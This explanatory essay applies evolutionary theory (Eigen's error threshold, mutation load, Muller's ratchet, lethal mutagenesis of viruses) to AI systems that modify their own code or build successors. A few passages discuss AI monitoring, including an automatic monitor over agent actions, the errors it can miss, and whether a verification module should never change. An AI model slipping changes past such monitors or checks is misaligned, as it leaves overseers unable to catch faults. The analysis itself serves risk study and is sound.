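# Optimal mutation rates and error thresholds as models for AI self-modification

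## What mutation and self-modification have in common

In evolutionary biology, the optimal mutation rate is the rate of inherited change at which a population adapts fastest. The error threshold, which the chemist Manfred Eigen derived, is the mutation rate above which selection can no longer keep the best sequence in the population. Both ideas concern a problem that living things share with the AI systems that now alter their own code or help build their successors. A system must change to improve, since a perfect copy is never better than its original, but each change can damage the abilities that produced it, including the ability to make the next change well. For example, if a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) miscompiles itself, the fault can pass into every later version it builds.

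Self-modification here means a change that an AI system makes to its own or its successor's code, weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network), tools or training process, and that later versions inherit. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) uses the word more narrowly, for tricks such as a virus rewriting its own text to escape detection while its algorithm stays the same. It calls software that tunes its own performance self-improving, and software that also improves its ability to improve recursively self-improving. The definition used here covers both kinds of self-improvement, provided that later versions inherit the change.

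### The vocabulary of mutation and selection

Inheritance is the passing of information from parent to offspring. When the bacterium *Escherichia coli* divides, for example, each daughter cell gets a copy of its chromosome, which is about 4.6 million chemical letters long. A mutation is a change in that information. The mutation that causes sickle-cell disease changes a single letter in the gene for a blood protein, and the altered protein can bend red blood cells out of shape.

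Selection is the difference in survival and reproduction that inherited differences cause. If an antibiotic is added to a flask of bacteria, the descendants of the few cells with a resistance mutation soon make up the whole culture. Fitness measures this difference as the expected number of descendants of a type, so if one type of cell leaves 2.0 surviving descendants per generation and another leaves 1.9, the second is 5% less fit. An AI lineage has no offspring to count in this way, so its fitness has to mean whatever decides which version people or programs keep and build upon, such as a benchmark score or a manager's judgement.

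A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible sequence or design. For example, a design with two switches might have a fitness of 1.0 when both are off, 0.9 when only one is on, and 1.2 when both are on. A lineage that starts with both off and accepts only single steps upward will stay at 1.0, which biologists and engineers both call a local maximum. Yampolskiy saw the same difficulty for software, where local maxima may make it impossible to guarantee that a self-improving system never becomes less capable, even temporarily.

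Genetic drift is random change in the frequencies of types because a population is finite. Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, ran an experiment in which drift acted at close to full strength. They grew 96 lines of yeast for about 1,511 generations each, restarting each line from a single cell 80 times. Each time, the whole line inherited that cell's mutations, good or bad.

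The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealised population that shows the same amount of drift. When a population grows and shrinks, Ne is close to the harmonic mean of its sizes, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. Between bottlenecks, each yeast line grew from one cell to roughly half a million, doubling about 19 times. The harmonic mean of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on over 19 generations is 19 divided by almost exactly 2, or about 9.5, which is close to Liu and Zhang's estimate of about 10.

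Selection reliably outweighs drift only when a mutation's effect on fitness is larger than roughly 1/Ne. For the yeast lines, that threshold is about 10%, but most mutations change fitness by about 1% or less, so selection rarely determined which mutations persisted. Liu and Zhang's table of natural populations gives an Ne of 400 million for *E. coli* and 10,000 for humans.

Mutation load is the proportion by which recurrent harmful mutations reduce a population's mean fitness. Suppose cells without harmful mutations leave 2.00 descendants each, but the population averages 1.98 because some cells always carry a new harmful mutation that selection has not yet removed. The load is then 1%.

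### Why random changes mostly do harm

Mutations range from lethal through neutral to beneficial. Cells read genes in three-letter words, most of which stand for an amino acid (a building block of proteins). Several words can stand for the same amino acid, so some mutations are nearly harmless. Of the 549 single-letter changes possible in the 61 words that code for amino acids, 134 leave the amino acid unchanged, 392 swap it for another, and 23 create a stop signal that cuts the protein short. Whether a mutation is neutral also depends on the effective population size (Ne). A mutation that lowers fitness by 0.01% is neutral for practical purposes when Ne is 10, but plainly harmful when Ne is 400 million.

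Mutations that have an effect are much more often harmful than helpful. Liu and Zhang's yeast lines gained 879 mutations each on average, and their growth slowed by 41%. If every mutation had cut growth by the same fraction, that fraction would be about 0.06%, but the same average could result from many slightly harmful mutations or a few very harmful ones. The result is also less general than it looks, because Liu and Zhang had deleted a DNA-repair gene to speed up mutation, which left 764 of the 879 mutations as insertions or deletions, and because three lines died before anyone could measure them. Still, if helpful and harmful mutations had been equally common and equally strong, average growth should have stayed about the same.

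The mutations also changed how accurately the yeast copied its DNA. After putting the repair gene back, Liu and Zhang measured mutation rates in 44 lines and found that they ranged from a hundredth of the original rate to 26 times it. Nineteen lines had clearly become less accurate and 13 clearly more accurate. Undirected change can therefore alter the process that makes later changes, and does not always make it worse.

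Random changes to a working system usually do harm, partly because far more arrangements of parts fail than work, and partly because earlier selection has already set most of the system's parts well. The better the system is, the more likely a random change is to harm it. If a machine has 100 switches and 90 are in the right position, flipping one at random does harm 90% of the time. If 99 are right, it does harm 99% of the time.

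Deliberate change has a milder version of this problem. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising program that speeds up other software. Run on its own source code, it might gain perhaps 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more passes. Those numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern is familiar to anyone who has tuned a program. The optimiser runs out of improvements without breaking itself, because it does not make changes at random. The main dispute about comparing mutation with self-modification is how far that advantage extends.

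### Self-modification in 2026

In 2015 Yampolskiy wrote that recursive self-improvement was purely theoretical. In 2026 it exists in partial form, with people still involved. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and acts through tools, edit software that can include their own instructions, tools and surrounding code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Laboratories also use their models for part of the research on the next models. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement), meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.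 More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at level 5. Anthropic compiled the figure itself from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-made work carries risks. Outsiders have little to check the figure against. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary company disclosures. Yampolskiy called such a mixture of human scientists and software "indirect" recursive improvement, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* that the automation of AI research by AI "has only just begun".

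### Three meanings of "rate"

Reports on how fast AI improves itself usually measure an outcome, the speed at which test scores rise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because people used AI as a research assistant. The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses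 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's own statements are no more certain. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI speeds up the research but found it hard to say by how much. Days later the company declared that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this declaration on what it expects from future models rather than on its current ones.

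All these figures correspond to the speed of adaptation in biology. That speed depends on the mutation rate, but a higher mutation rate can slow adaptation. "Rate of self-modification" should describe the changes a system makes, as the mutation rate does, rather than the resulting improvement. Even then, the term combines how often the system makes changes, how large each one is, and what share of them contain undetected errors.

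Frequency is the easiest to regulate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), pledged that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on the capabilities of future models. He recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or one every month or two, so the wait covers between a quarter and a half of that interval. As worded, the pledge allows Anthropic to keep using the previous model for this research during the wait. It therefore delays when a new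 model starts to contribute, but does not necessarily reduce the total number of changes.

The size of a change varies at least as much. A mutation can replace one letter of DNA or duplicate a whole chromosome, and an AI system can correct one line in a tool or retrain every weight in its successor. A waiting period between changes doesn't limit their size, and Yampolskiy thought that recursive self-improvement might replace most of a system's source code from one generation to the next.

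The share of undetected errors is the hardest of the quantities to observe. Anthropic sends every action of its internal research and engineering agents through an automatic monitor, which examined more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and, as Mint reports, blocked about one in 47,000. That ratio doesn't include what the monitor missed, and most agent actions are not changes that a later model inherits. More frequent changes can also raise the share of undetected errors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. If changes arrive faster than reviewers can read them, either the changes wait or they are checked less thoroughly.

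Suppose a new version contains *n* changes, and a share *p* of them carry a harmful error that no test catches. The version then has *np* new faults on average. Twenty changes with *p* at 5% give one fault, and so do 1,000 changes with *p* at 0.1%. In biology, *np* corresponds to the genomic deleterious mutation rate, U, which is the mean number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation. As a rough guide to U in nature, Liu and Zhang list the number of new single-letter mutations per generation in the part of the genome where selection can act: 0.00083 in *E. coli* (about one cell in 1,200 gets one), 0.0017 in yeast and 2.9 in humans.

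Such a count ignores a fault's size and position. A fault in a rarely used tool adds one to U, and so does a fault in the code that tests later changes, even though the second fault will let more faults through next time.

### Which quantities correspond

Some of these biological terms apply to AI more closely than others. Copying, for example, is a loose match. DNA picks up errors while a cell copies it, but a computer can copy a file of weights exactly and verify the result, so an AI lineage gets its faults from edits and retraining. The table marks how closely each pair of terms matches.

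| Evolutionary quantity | Nearest AI counterpart | How well the pairing holds |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Code, weights, tools and training process that the next version inherits | Fairly well |
| Generation | One version from which developers or agents build the next | Doubtful: old and new versions work side by side |
| Mutation | A change that later versions inherit | Doubtful: the designer usually has a reason for it and can test it first |
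| Per-site mutation rate (u) | Chance that one unit of the design ends up wrong | Doubtful: code has lines, but retraining shifts many weights together |
| Genomic deleterious mutation rate (U) | Mean number of harmful changes per version that pass all tests | Well in principle, though hard to count |
| Fitness | Whatever decides which version survives | Doubtful: a test score can rise while untested abilities decline |
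| Fitness landscape | The value of that criterion for every possible design | Fairly well, until developers change the tests |
| Genetic drift | Noise in evaluation, and accidents that decide which version survives | Doubtful: repeated testing can reduce the noise |
| Effective population size (Ne) | Number of versions in real competition | Very doubtful: a laboratory may build on a single line |
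| Mutation load | Performance lost to inherited faults | Fairly well for one lineage; there may be no population to average over |
| Conserved DNA sequence | Code that must never change | Fairly well, if something enforces the rule |

Yampolskiy made the last of these comparisons himself. Some stretches of DNA stay almost identical across related species, and he asked whether a self-improving system would also need segments that never change, such as its encoded goals or the module that verifies new versions. He was more doubtful about fitness, because a general-purpose system may improve in one area while getting worse in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is better.

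The table leaves out rollback, the return to a stored earlier version after a change proves harmful, because wild organisms have nothing like it. A bacterium that has lost a gene has no archived copy to restore, whereas a laboratory that has kept an AI's old weights and code can restore them if it notices the fault before building too much on the changed version.

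## The error threshold: how much copying error a lineage can survive

Without rollback, a lineage keeps a good sequence only by copying it correctly often enough. In 1971 Eigen calculated how often that has to be. He was thinking of the origin of life, when molecules of RNA (a close chemical relative of DNA) may have copied themselves before cells existed. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* (Drossel, 2018) reviews his model, which places self-copying molecules in a tank. A steady flow brings in building blocks and carries molecules away. The total number of molecules stays constant, so one kind can become more common only if others become rarer.

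### Eigen's calculation

Suppose that one sequence, L letters long, makes σ copies of itself in the time that any other sequence makes one. Each letter comes out wrong with probability u, whatever happens to the letters around it. A copy is perfect only if all L letters come out right, so the copying fidelity is

Q = (1 − u)^L

Let x be the best sequence's share of the population. In one generation the best sequence makes σx copies, of which Qσx are perfect, and all the other sequences together make 1 − x. Dividing the perfect copies by the total gives the share in the next generation:

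x′ = Qσx / (1 + (σ − 1)x)

This leaves out back mutation, in which a second error undoes the first. Back mutation is rare enough to ignore in a long sequence. If a copy has one fault among 100 letters, a second error would have to fall on that same letter and change it to the right one of three alternatives to undo it.

While the best sequence is rare, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, and the share changes by a factor of Qσ per generation. If Qσ is above 1, the sequence spreads. As it becomes common it competes more and more with its own copies, and its share stops changing when x′ equals x, which happens at

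x = (Qσ − 1) / (σ − 1)

If Qσ is below 1, the best sequence makes up a smaller share of the tank every generation and eventually disappears, even though it copies itself faster than any other. The error threshold is the point where Qσ equals 1, so at least one copy in σ has to be perfect for the sequence to survive.

Taking logarithms shows that the length L must stay below ln σ / −ln(1 − u), which is very nearly ln σ / u for small u. Since Lu is the mean number of errors per copy, a copy can contain no more than about ln σ errors on average.

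### A worked case

If the best sequence copies itself ten times as fast as its rivals (σ = 10) and one letter in a hundred is miscopied (u = 0.01), the approximate formula gives a maximum length of 230 letters and the exact formula gives 229.

| Length L | Share of copies that are perfect (Q) | Qσ | Best sequence's share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.04 | 89% |
| 50 | 61% | 6.05 | 56% |
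| 100 | 37% | 3.66 | 30% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.34 | 4% |
| 229 | 10% | 1.001 | 0.01% |
| 250 | 8% | 0.81 | 0 |

The best sequence becomes a minority long before its length reaches the limit. At 100 letters it makes up only 30% of the population, because 63% of its copies are faulty. At 250 letters it can't persist, even if every molecule in the tank starts with it. Its share falls to 8% after one generation, 4% after two and 2% after three.

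Increasing the best sequence's advantage, σ, raises the length limit surprisingly little. Doubling σ from 10 to 20 raises the limit from 229 letters to 298, while halving u from 0.01 to 0.005 raises it to 459. To get about the same gain from σ, the best sequence would have to copy itself 100 times as fast as its rivals. This is because σ enters the threshold condition only once, while every added letter multiplies the fidelity by 1 − u again. A sequence of 1,000 letters would need an advantage of about 23,000 at the original error rate, but an advantage of ten would be enough if u fell to 0.0023.

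The same model gives the mutation load. At equilibrium the mean rate of reproduction is exactly Qσ, compared with σ for a population without errors, so the load is 1 − Q. At 100 letters the load is 63%, however large σ is. At the threshold the mean rate is 1, the same as the mutants' rate, so the best sequence no longer raises the population's mean rate.

### Eigen's paradox

Early self-copying molecules would have made far more than one error per hundred letters. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* (Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg, 2005) uses 5% per letter as a plausible error rate for copying by a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. At that rate, the limit is 44 letters with an advantage of ten, and only 89 even with an advantage of 100. For comparison, one yeast transfer RNA, a small molecule with the simple job of carrying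 an amino acid, has 76 letters.

Machinery that corrects copying errors takes a long sequence to encode, but without that machinery, errors keep sequences too short to encode it. This is Eigen's paradox. *Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* (Szilágyi, Könnyű and Czárán, 2020) sorts the proposed solutions into two families.

In one family of explanations, length and accuracy rise together in small steps. With a tenfold advantage, cutting the error rate from 5% to 4% raises the limit from 44 letters to 56, and cutting it to 3% raises the limit to 75. The difficulty is that each gain in accuracy has to come from a molecule short enough for the current limit.

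The other family spreads the information over several short sequences, each below the limit, that depend on one another and so persist together. Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed a circle of such sequences, the hypercycle, in which each molecule helps the next to replicate. The hypercycle is fragile because a mutant that benefits from this help without helping the next molecule can spread and break the circle. Szilágyi and colleagues favour an arrangement in which each type of molecule contributes one step to making the building blocks they all use. They also acknowledge that no account of how life began is generally accepted.

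The paradox is a constraint only if Eigen's formula is roughly right about real molecules. The formula assumes an extreme fitness landscape, in which one sequence is good and all others are equally bad. Much of the later work relaxes that assumption.

### An ordinary balance between mutation and selection

In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, Frank (2011) argues that the error threshold is equivalent to a classical result in population genetics, J. B. S. Haldane's balance between mutation and selection. Mutation keeps adding a harmful variant of a gene, and selection keeps removing it. The two processes balance when the variant's frequency equals u/s, where u is the rate at which mutation produces the variant and s is the fraction by which the variant reduces fitness.

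Eigen's result follows from this formula if we treat the whole sequence as a single gene. The chance that copying spoils it is 1 − Q, and a spoiled sequence loses a fraction 1 − 1/σ of its fitness. With 100 letters, these values are 0.634 and 0.9, so the mutants' frequency is 0.634 / 0.9, or 70%, which leaves 30% for the best sequence, as in the table. The threshold is the point where the classical formula gives a mutant frequency of 100%. Frank is therefore right about the mechanism. Eigen added that the mutation rate depends on length, which turned a statement about one harmful variant into a limit on how much information a lineage can keep.

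Frank's version of the limit is harder to reconcile with Eigen's. He reasons that a sequence of n letters picks up n × u mutations per copy, each reducing fitness by s. The expected damage is therefore n × u × s. If this exceeds the maximum fitness, which he sets at 1, selection can achieve nothing, so the length must stay below 1/(u × s). In the worked case, where s = 0.9, Frank's limit is 111 letters and Eigen's is 229.

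The two limits also change in opposite directions as mutations become less harmful. If a mutation removes only half of fitness (σ = 2), Frank's limit rises to 200 letters and Eigen's falls to 68. Frank compares the average damage per copy with total fitness, so milder mutations raise his limit. Eigen compares the best sequence with its competitors, and milder mutations lower his limit because they leave those competitors stronger. Anyone applying a number from this theory to another kind of lineage has to decide which comparison matters there.

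### When the threshold disappears

In Eigen's landscape, the first fault removes a sequence's whole advantage, and further faults have no effect on fitness. Selection therefore doesn't keep mutants near the best sequence, and their descendants drift away from it. If every fault instead reduces fitness by the same factor, selection acts against each additional fault, however many a sequence already has. Drossel shows that such a multiplicative landscape has no error threshold.

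This follows from the classical formula, in which each site reaches its own balance, with a fault at frequency u/s, regardless of how many other sites there are. If u is 0.01 and s is 0.5, meaning each fault halves fitness, then 2% of copies have a fault at any given site. A sequence of 250 letters has five faults on average, and about 0.6% of the population has none. At 500 letters the average is ten faults, and about 0.004% has none. Perfect sequences become very rare, but there is no threshold at 229 letters or at any other length. The limit applies to each site separately, and selection can maintain the correct letter there as long as an error reduces fitness by a fraction greater than u.

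A sharp threshold returns if fitness falls only to a minimum level, after which further faults make no difference. Drossel estimates that the population leaves the fitness peak when the mean number of errors per copy reaches roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the peak fitness and that minimum, which is Eigen's condition again. If more than some fixed number of faults is lethal instead, every surviving sequence is close to the best one, so the population never disperses.

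Barbosa, Donangelo and Souza (2011), in *Quasispecies dynamics with network constraints*, simulated an intermediate case in which each fault halved fitness and a random network determined which sequences could mutate into which. One parameter controlled both the number of routes in the network and how often mutations followed them. Across 10,000 networks per setting, the best sequence lost its dominance gradually as the parameter rose roughly tenfold. The sequences were only 10 and 14 letters long, and a short sequence blurs any threshold, so the simulations alone would not rule out a sharper change in longer ones. The smooth fitness landscape is the better explanation for the gradual decline, since it produces one at any length.

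Researchers disagree over whether a system has an error threshold partly because they define the term differently. Drossel notes that some mean the mutation rate at which the population scatters across the space of sequences, while others mean the rate at which the fittest sequence disappears. In Eigen's landscape, both happen at the same rate. On a multiplicative landscape, the population never scatters, but above some mutation rate the fittest sequence appears only when a back mutation recreates it.

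### Changes that make no difference

Many mutations leave a molecule working as before, and then there is no single best sequence to lose. What matters is whether the phenotype, the trait that the sequence produces, survives. Takeuchi and colleagues worked out a threshold for phenotypes. Let λ be the mutational robustness, here the share of single-letter changes that leave the phenotype intact. If changes don't influence one another, only a fraction 1 − λ of errors counts, and the chance of a copy that still works is

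(1 − u(1 − λ))^L

With λ = 0, this is Eigen's Q, and the limit for σ = 10 and u = 0.01 is again 229 letters. The limit rises to 382 letters if 40% of changes are neutral, and to 459 if half are, the same limit that halving the error rate would give. Even if 90% of changes were neutral, the limit would be about 2,300 letters. Takeuchi and colleagues conclude that neutral changes raise the threshold but don't remove it.

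An earlier formula implied that neutral mutations could remove the error threshold. It gave every faulty copy the same chance λ of working, however many errors it contained. With a tenfold advantage, a λ of only 10% would be enough to keep the phenotype at any error rate, because one faulty copy in ten would still work. But near the threshold, copies tend to contain several errors. When λ is 0.4, a copy with three errors works only if all three are neutral, which has a probability of 0.4³, or about 6%.

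Takeuchi and colleagues tested their formula on simulated RNA. They started with 10,000 copies of the 76-letter yeast transfer RNA and used a folding program to predict the shape of every new sequence. Molecules that folded into the original cloverleaf copied themselves ten times as fast as the rest. With no neutral changes, the threshold would have been an error rate of about 0.030 per letter. The measured fraction of neutral changes, λ, was about 0.4, for which the formula gives a threshold of 0.050. In the simulations, the cloverleaf disappeared between 0.045 and 0.048. The shortfall is probably due to the finite population, since the formula is for an infinite one.

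The agreement is better than expected, given that changes in a folding molecule influence one another. Among molecules with five changes that were each harmless alone, up to 35% no longer folded correctly. The formula still works because copies that keep their shape have few changes, about 1.6 on average at the predicted threshold, so the changes have few chances to interact.

Robustness also evolved during the simulations. The original transfer RNA had a λ of 0.31, and the descendants that took over at high error rates had a λ of about 0.40. Selection for robustness can even favour a type that grows more slowly but whose close mutants nearly all work, which biologists call survival of the flattest. However, Takeuchi and colleagues found that the average λ of random RNA sequences falls as they get longer, so a lineage can't rely on robustness to sustain a longer sequence.

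### Losing the best sequence and dying out

Eigen's tank always contains the same number of molecules, so the population in his model can't go extinct. When the error rate crosses the threshold, worse sequences replace the best one and keep replicating. Whether a real population dies out depends on the absolute number of surviving offspring, which Eigen's formula doesn't include.

Suppose the best type leaves 20 surviving offspring and all other types leave two. The ratio is ten, as before, and the best type vanishes beyond 229 letters, but the remaining population still doubles every generation. Now suppose the best type leaves three offspring and the others leave 0.3, which is again a ratio of ten. At equilibrium the population averages 3Q offspring each, which falls below one once the sequence is 110 letters long. At 120 letters the population shrinks toward extinction by about 10% per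 generation, while the best type's share of it remains at 22%.

*Theory of Lethal Mutagenesis for Viruses* (Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke, 2007) bases its account of extinction on this distinction. Researchers had routinely cited Eigen's theory to explain how mutation-causing drugs might eliminate a virus, although no formal theory of that process existed. Bull and colleagues proposed that a virus dies out if each genotype produces, on average, fewer than one descendant that infects a new cell. They compared this to eradicating a disease, which requires that each case cause fewer than one new case on average.

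### Muller's ratchet

A small population can lose its best type even when copying is accurate enough to satisfy Eigen's condition. The geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out that in a finite asexual population, the individuals with the fewest mutations may all, by chance, fail to reproduce. If back mutation is negligible, the population cannot regain that type. Individuals with one more mutation are then the best left, and in time they are lost the same way. This irreversible process is called Muller's ratchet.

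The theory gives the size of the least-mutated class on a multiplicative landscape. If U is the mean number of new harmful mutations per genome and each reduces fitness by a fraction s, the number of faults per individual follows a Poisson distribution with mean U/s, so a share e^(−U/s) of the population has none. With U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the average individual has five faults and 0.67% of individuals have none. About 90% of copies have no new faults, which is very accurate by Eigen's standard. In a population of a million, the fault-free class has about 6,700 members and is fairly safe. In a population of 1,000 it has about seven, and chance can eliminate it within a few generations. Each such loss is one turn of the ratchet and lowers the population's fitness by 2%, so after 50 turns the population has lost 64% of its original fitness.

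This process lowers fitness fastest when mutations are moderately harmful (intermediate values of s), according to a study by Higgs and Woodcock that Drossel cites. Selection removes very harmful mutations before they can spread, and very mild ones do little damage when they spread. Liu and Zhang's yeast lines passed through a single cell 80 times. This was close to the most extreme ratchet possible, because the least damaged cell had no better chance than any other of founding the next round.

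The ratchet can also speed itself up, a process biologists call mutational meltdown. When fitness falls so far that individuals no longer replace themselves, the population shrinks, drift gets stronger, and the next loss comes sooner.

Drossel doubts that populations of reasonable size suffer much from the ratchet. A large population slows it so much that it may not matter within the population's lifetime. Beneficial mutations and mutations that compensate for earlier damage also counteract it. Recombination, in which individuals exchange parts of their genomes, can combine undamaged parts to restore a fault-free type. The ratchet plausibly affects small asexual populations and the Y chromosome, which mostly cannot recombine.

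A finite population also lowers the mutation rate at which Eigen's own threshold occurs. In the simulations that Drossel reviews, the reduction was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the population size.

### A threshold that depends on history

Szilágyi and colleagues simulated a cooperating community of RNA molecules and found that the error threshold depended on what had happened before the error rate rose. They placed the molecules on a grid of 300 by 300 sites. Making building blocks required three chemical activities, and a molecule could copy itself only if nearby molecules supplied all three. A folding program determined which activities each molecule had, how fast it could copy itself and how soon it decayed. Mutation constantly produced parasites, which used building blocks without helping to make any.

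Thirty-five simulations were run at each error rate to count how many communities survived for 100,000 generations. In one set of runs, the error rate was at its final value from the start, and the threshold was 0.026 per letter. In the other set, the communities evolved at a combined error rate of 0.006 until their properties settled, and then the rate jumped to its final value. Their threshold was 0.066, about two and a half times as high. The molecules in this model typically evolve to a length of around 40 letters, so the higher threshold corresponds to about 2.6 errors per copy.

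Szilágyi and colleagues suggest that evolved communities withstand mutation better because they are generally more stable. Starting conditions also matter. The unadapted communities began with randomly assembled sequences, enriched with working ones, and had to improve them while errors were already frequent, whereas the adapted communities only had to keep what they had. A mature system may therefore tolerate an error rate under which it could not have developed.

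Even the unadapted communities tolerated almost three times the error rate that Eigen's calculation allows. Szilágyi and colleagues say this is because many mutations change a molecule's activity only slightly, and a harmful one affects only its neighbourhood. The runs also recorded a different kind of failure, the collapse of a whole community rather than the loss of one best sequence. The published thresholds come from a single combination of settings for how far molecules moved and how much length slowed their copying, so 0.066 applies only to this model.

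### Viruses near the limit

Organisms vary widely in how close they are to a possible threshold. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* puts the bacterial mutation rate at about one error per ten billion letters copied. Eigen's formula would allow a rate 5,000 times as high for a genome the size of *E. coli*'s with a tenfold advantage.

RNA viruses have a much smaller margin below the error threshold. According to *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice*, they make one error per 1,000 to 100,000 letters copied. *The Role of the Flavivirus Replicase in Viral Diversity and Adaptation* gives a rate of about one per 10,000 for flaviviruses, whose genomes have about 11,000 letters. At that rate, each copy has roughly one error on average, and only about a third of copies have none. Coronaviruses are the only RNA viruses that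 can cut out a wrong letter after adding it.

If RNA viruses are so close to the limit, a drug that raises their error rate might push them over it. Virologists call this lethal mutagenesis. Crotty, Cameron and Andino tested it with the antiviral drug ribavirin on poliovirus in *RNA virus error catastrophe* (2001). Ribavirin resembles one of the four building blocks of RNA, and the virus's copying enzyme sometimes inserts it by mistake. It pairs equally well with two different building blocks, so the next copy may contain the wrong one.

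Crotty and colleagues let poliovirus go through a single round of infection in the presence of the drug, then measured the mutations in the viral genomes and the genomes' ability to infect cells. *RNA virus error catastrophe* reports that a dose that raised mutagenesis 9.7-fold reduced infectivity by 99.3%. The researchers combined such measurements into a curve and concluded that normal poliovirus exists at the edge of viability.

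The experiment is good evidence that extra mutations disable the virus, but weaker evidence for a threshold. Suppose that some mutations are lethal, that each acts independently, and that a normal genome has 0.57 lethal mutations on average. A 9.7-fold increase in mutations would add about five lethal ones per genome, and e^(−5), or 0.7%, of genomes would escape them all. That matches the measured loss, but in this model infectivity declines exponentially, without a threshold. Doubling the mutation rate would leave 57% of normal infectivity, and tripling it would leave 32%. One round of infection also gives selection little time to act, whereas Eigen's threshold concerns the outcome of competition over many generations.

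Ribavirin is a further complication because it does more than cause mutations. *Influence of Ribavirin on Mumps Virus Population Diversity* lists several other effects, including a reduced supply of one of the building blocks of RNA and changes in the host's immune response. Crotty and colleagues measured the infectivity of the genomes themselves, which partly deals with this problem, because a drug that only slowed copying would reduce the number of genomes without making each one less infectious. Whether mutation explains ribavirin's effect in patients remains an open question, and Hadj Hassine, Ben M’hadheb and Menéndez-Arias (2022), in *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity*, still describe its mechanism of action as unclear.

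Drug resistance provides separate evidence. virology.ws' *Pushing viruses over the error threshold* describes a poliovirus that resists ribavirin through a single amino-acid change in its copying enzyme. The altered enzyme makes fewer errors even without the drug. If more accurate copying protects the virus, errors must account for a good part of the drug's effect.

Other experiments have driven viruses to extinction. *Arenaviruses and Lethal Mutagenesis. Prospects for New Ribavirin-based Interventions* credits the groups of Esteban Domingo and Pedro Lowenstein with doing this to foot-and-mouth disease virus and to a virus that infects mice. It also credits them with finding that extinction is more likely when there is little virus and its fitness is already low. This finding fits Bull and colleagues' condition better than Eigen's, which includes neither the amount of virus nor its absolute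 rate of reproduction.

A small increase in mutation can be enough to end a lineage. Hadj Hassine and colleagues cite experiments in which HIV lost its infectivity after repeated transfers between cultures containing a mutagen, although its mutation frequency had only doubled. Small losses compound. If each virus leaves an average of half a successful descendant per round, the population shrinks by 99.9% in ten rounds. Organisms with larger genomes and more accurate copying are hardier. Drossel mentions heavily mutated fruit flies that survived in the laboratory, though they competed poorly with normal ones.

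Viruses can also adapt while the mutagen is acting on them. *A Multi-Step Process of Viral Adaptation to a Mutagenic Nucleoside Analogue* describes a virus that escaped extinction by changing which kinds of errors it made. Such an escape may not work against a different drug. *Counteracting Quasispecies Adaptability* reports that another mutagen eliminated a ribavirin-resistant mutant.

Phage T7, a DNA virus that infects bacteria, can accumulate many mutations and still adapt. In *Experimental evolution of UV resistance in a phage*, researchers selected T7 for resistance to ultraviolet light, which damages DNA. After 11 cycles, rare mutations had appeared at nearly 11,000 of the genome's roughly 40,000 sites, and the average genome had about 49. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* puts the normal rate for some DNA phages at one to eight errors per ten million letters,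 or at most about 0.03 errors per copy of a genome of T7's size. The phage population still survived for at least 30 cycles, and by then a few candidate resistance mutations had become common.

Sequencing a whole population includes genomes that can no longer infect anything, so the 49 mutations do not show how many a working phage can tolerate. Their origin is also uncertain, because about 80% were of a single type that the usual repair of ultraviolet damage would not be expected to produce.

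## The optimal mutation rate: how often change pays

Bacteria copy their DNA thousands of times more accurately than Eigen's threshold requires, but they still make mistakes. In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why. If most mutations do harm, selection should favour every improvement in accuracy until the mutation rate reaches zero. Liu and Zhang quote him as writing that "no answer seems possible at present".

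### Three forces on the rate

Biologists now recognise three kinds of selection on the mutation rate. The first comes from harmful mutations, which push the rate down. A gene variant that makes a cell's copying enzyme less accurate may do the cell no direct harm, but an asexual cell's descendants inherit the variant together with the extra mutations it causes. Most of the mutations that affect survival or reproduction are harmful, so the variant tends to die out with its carriers.

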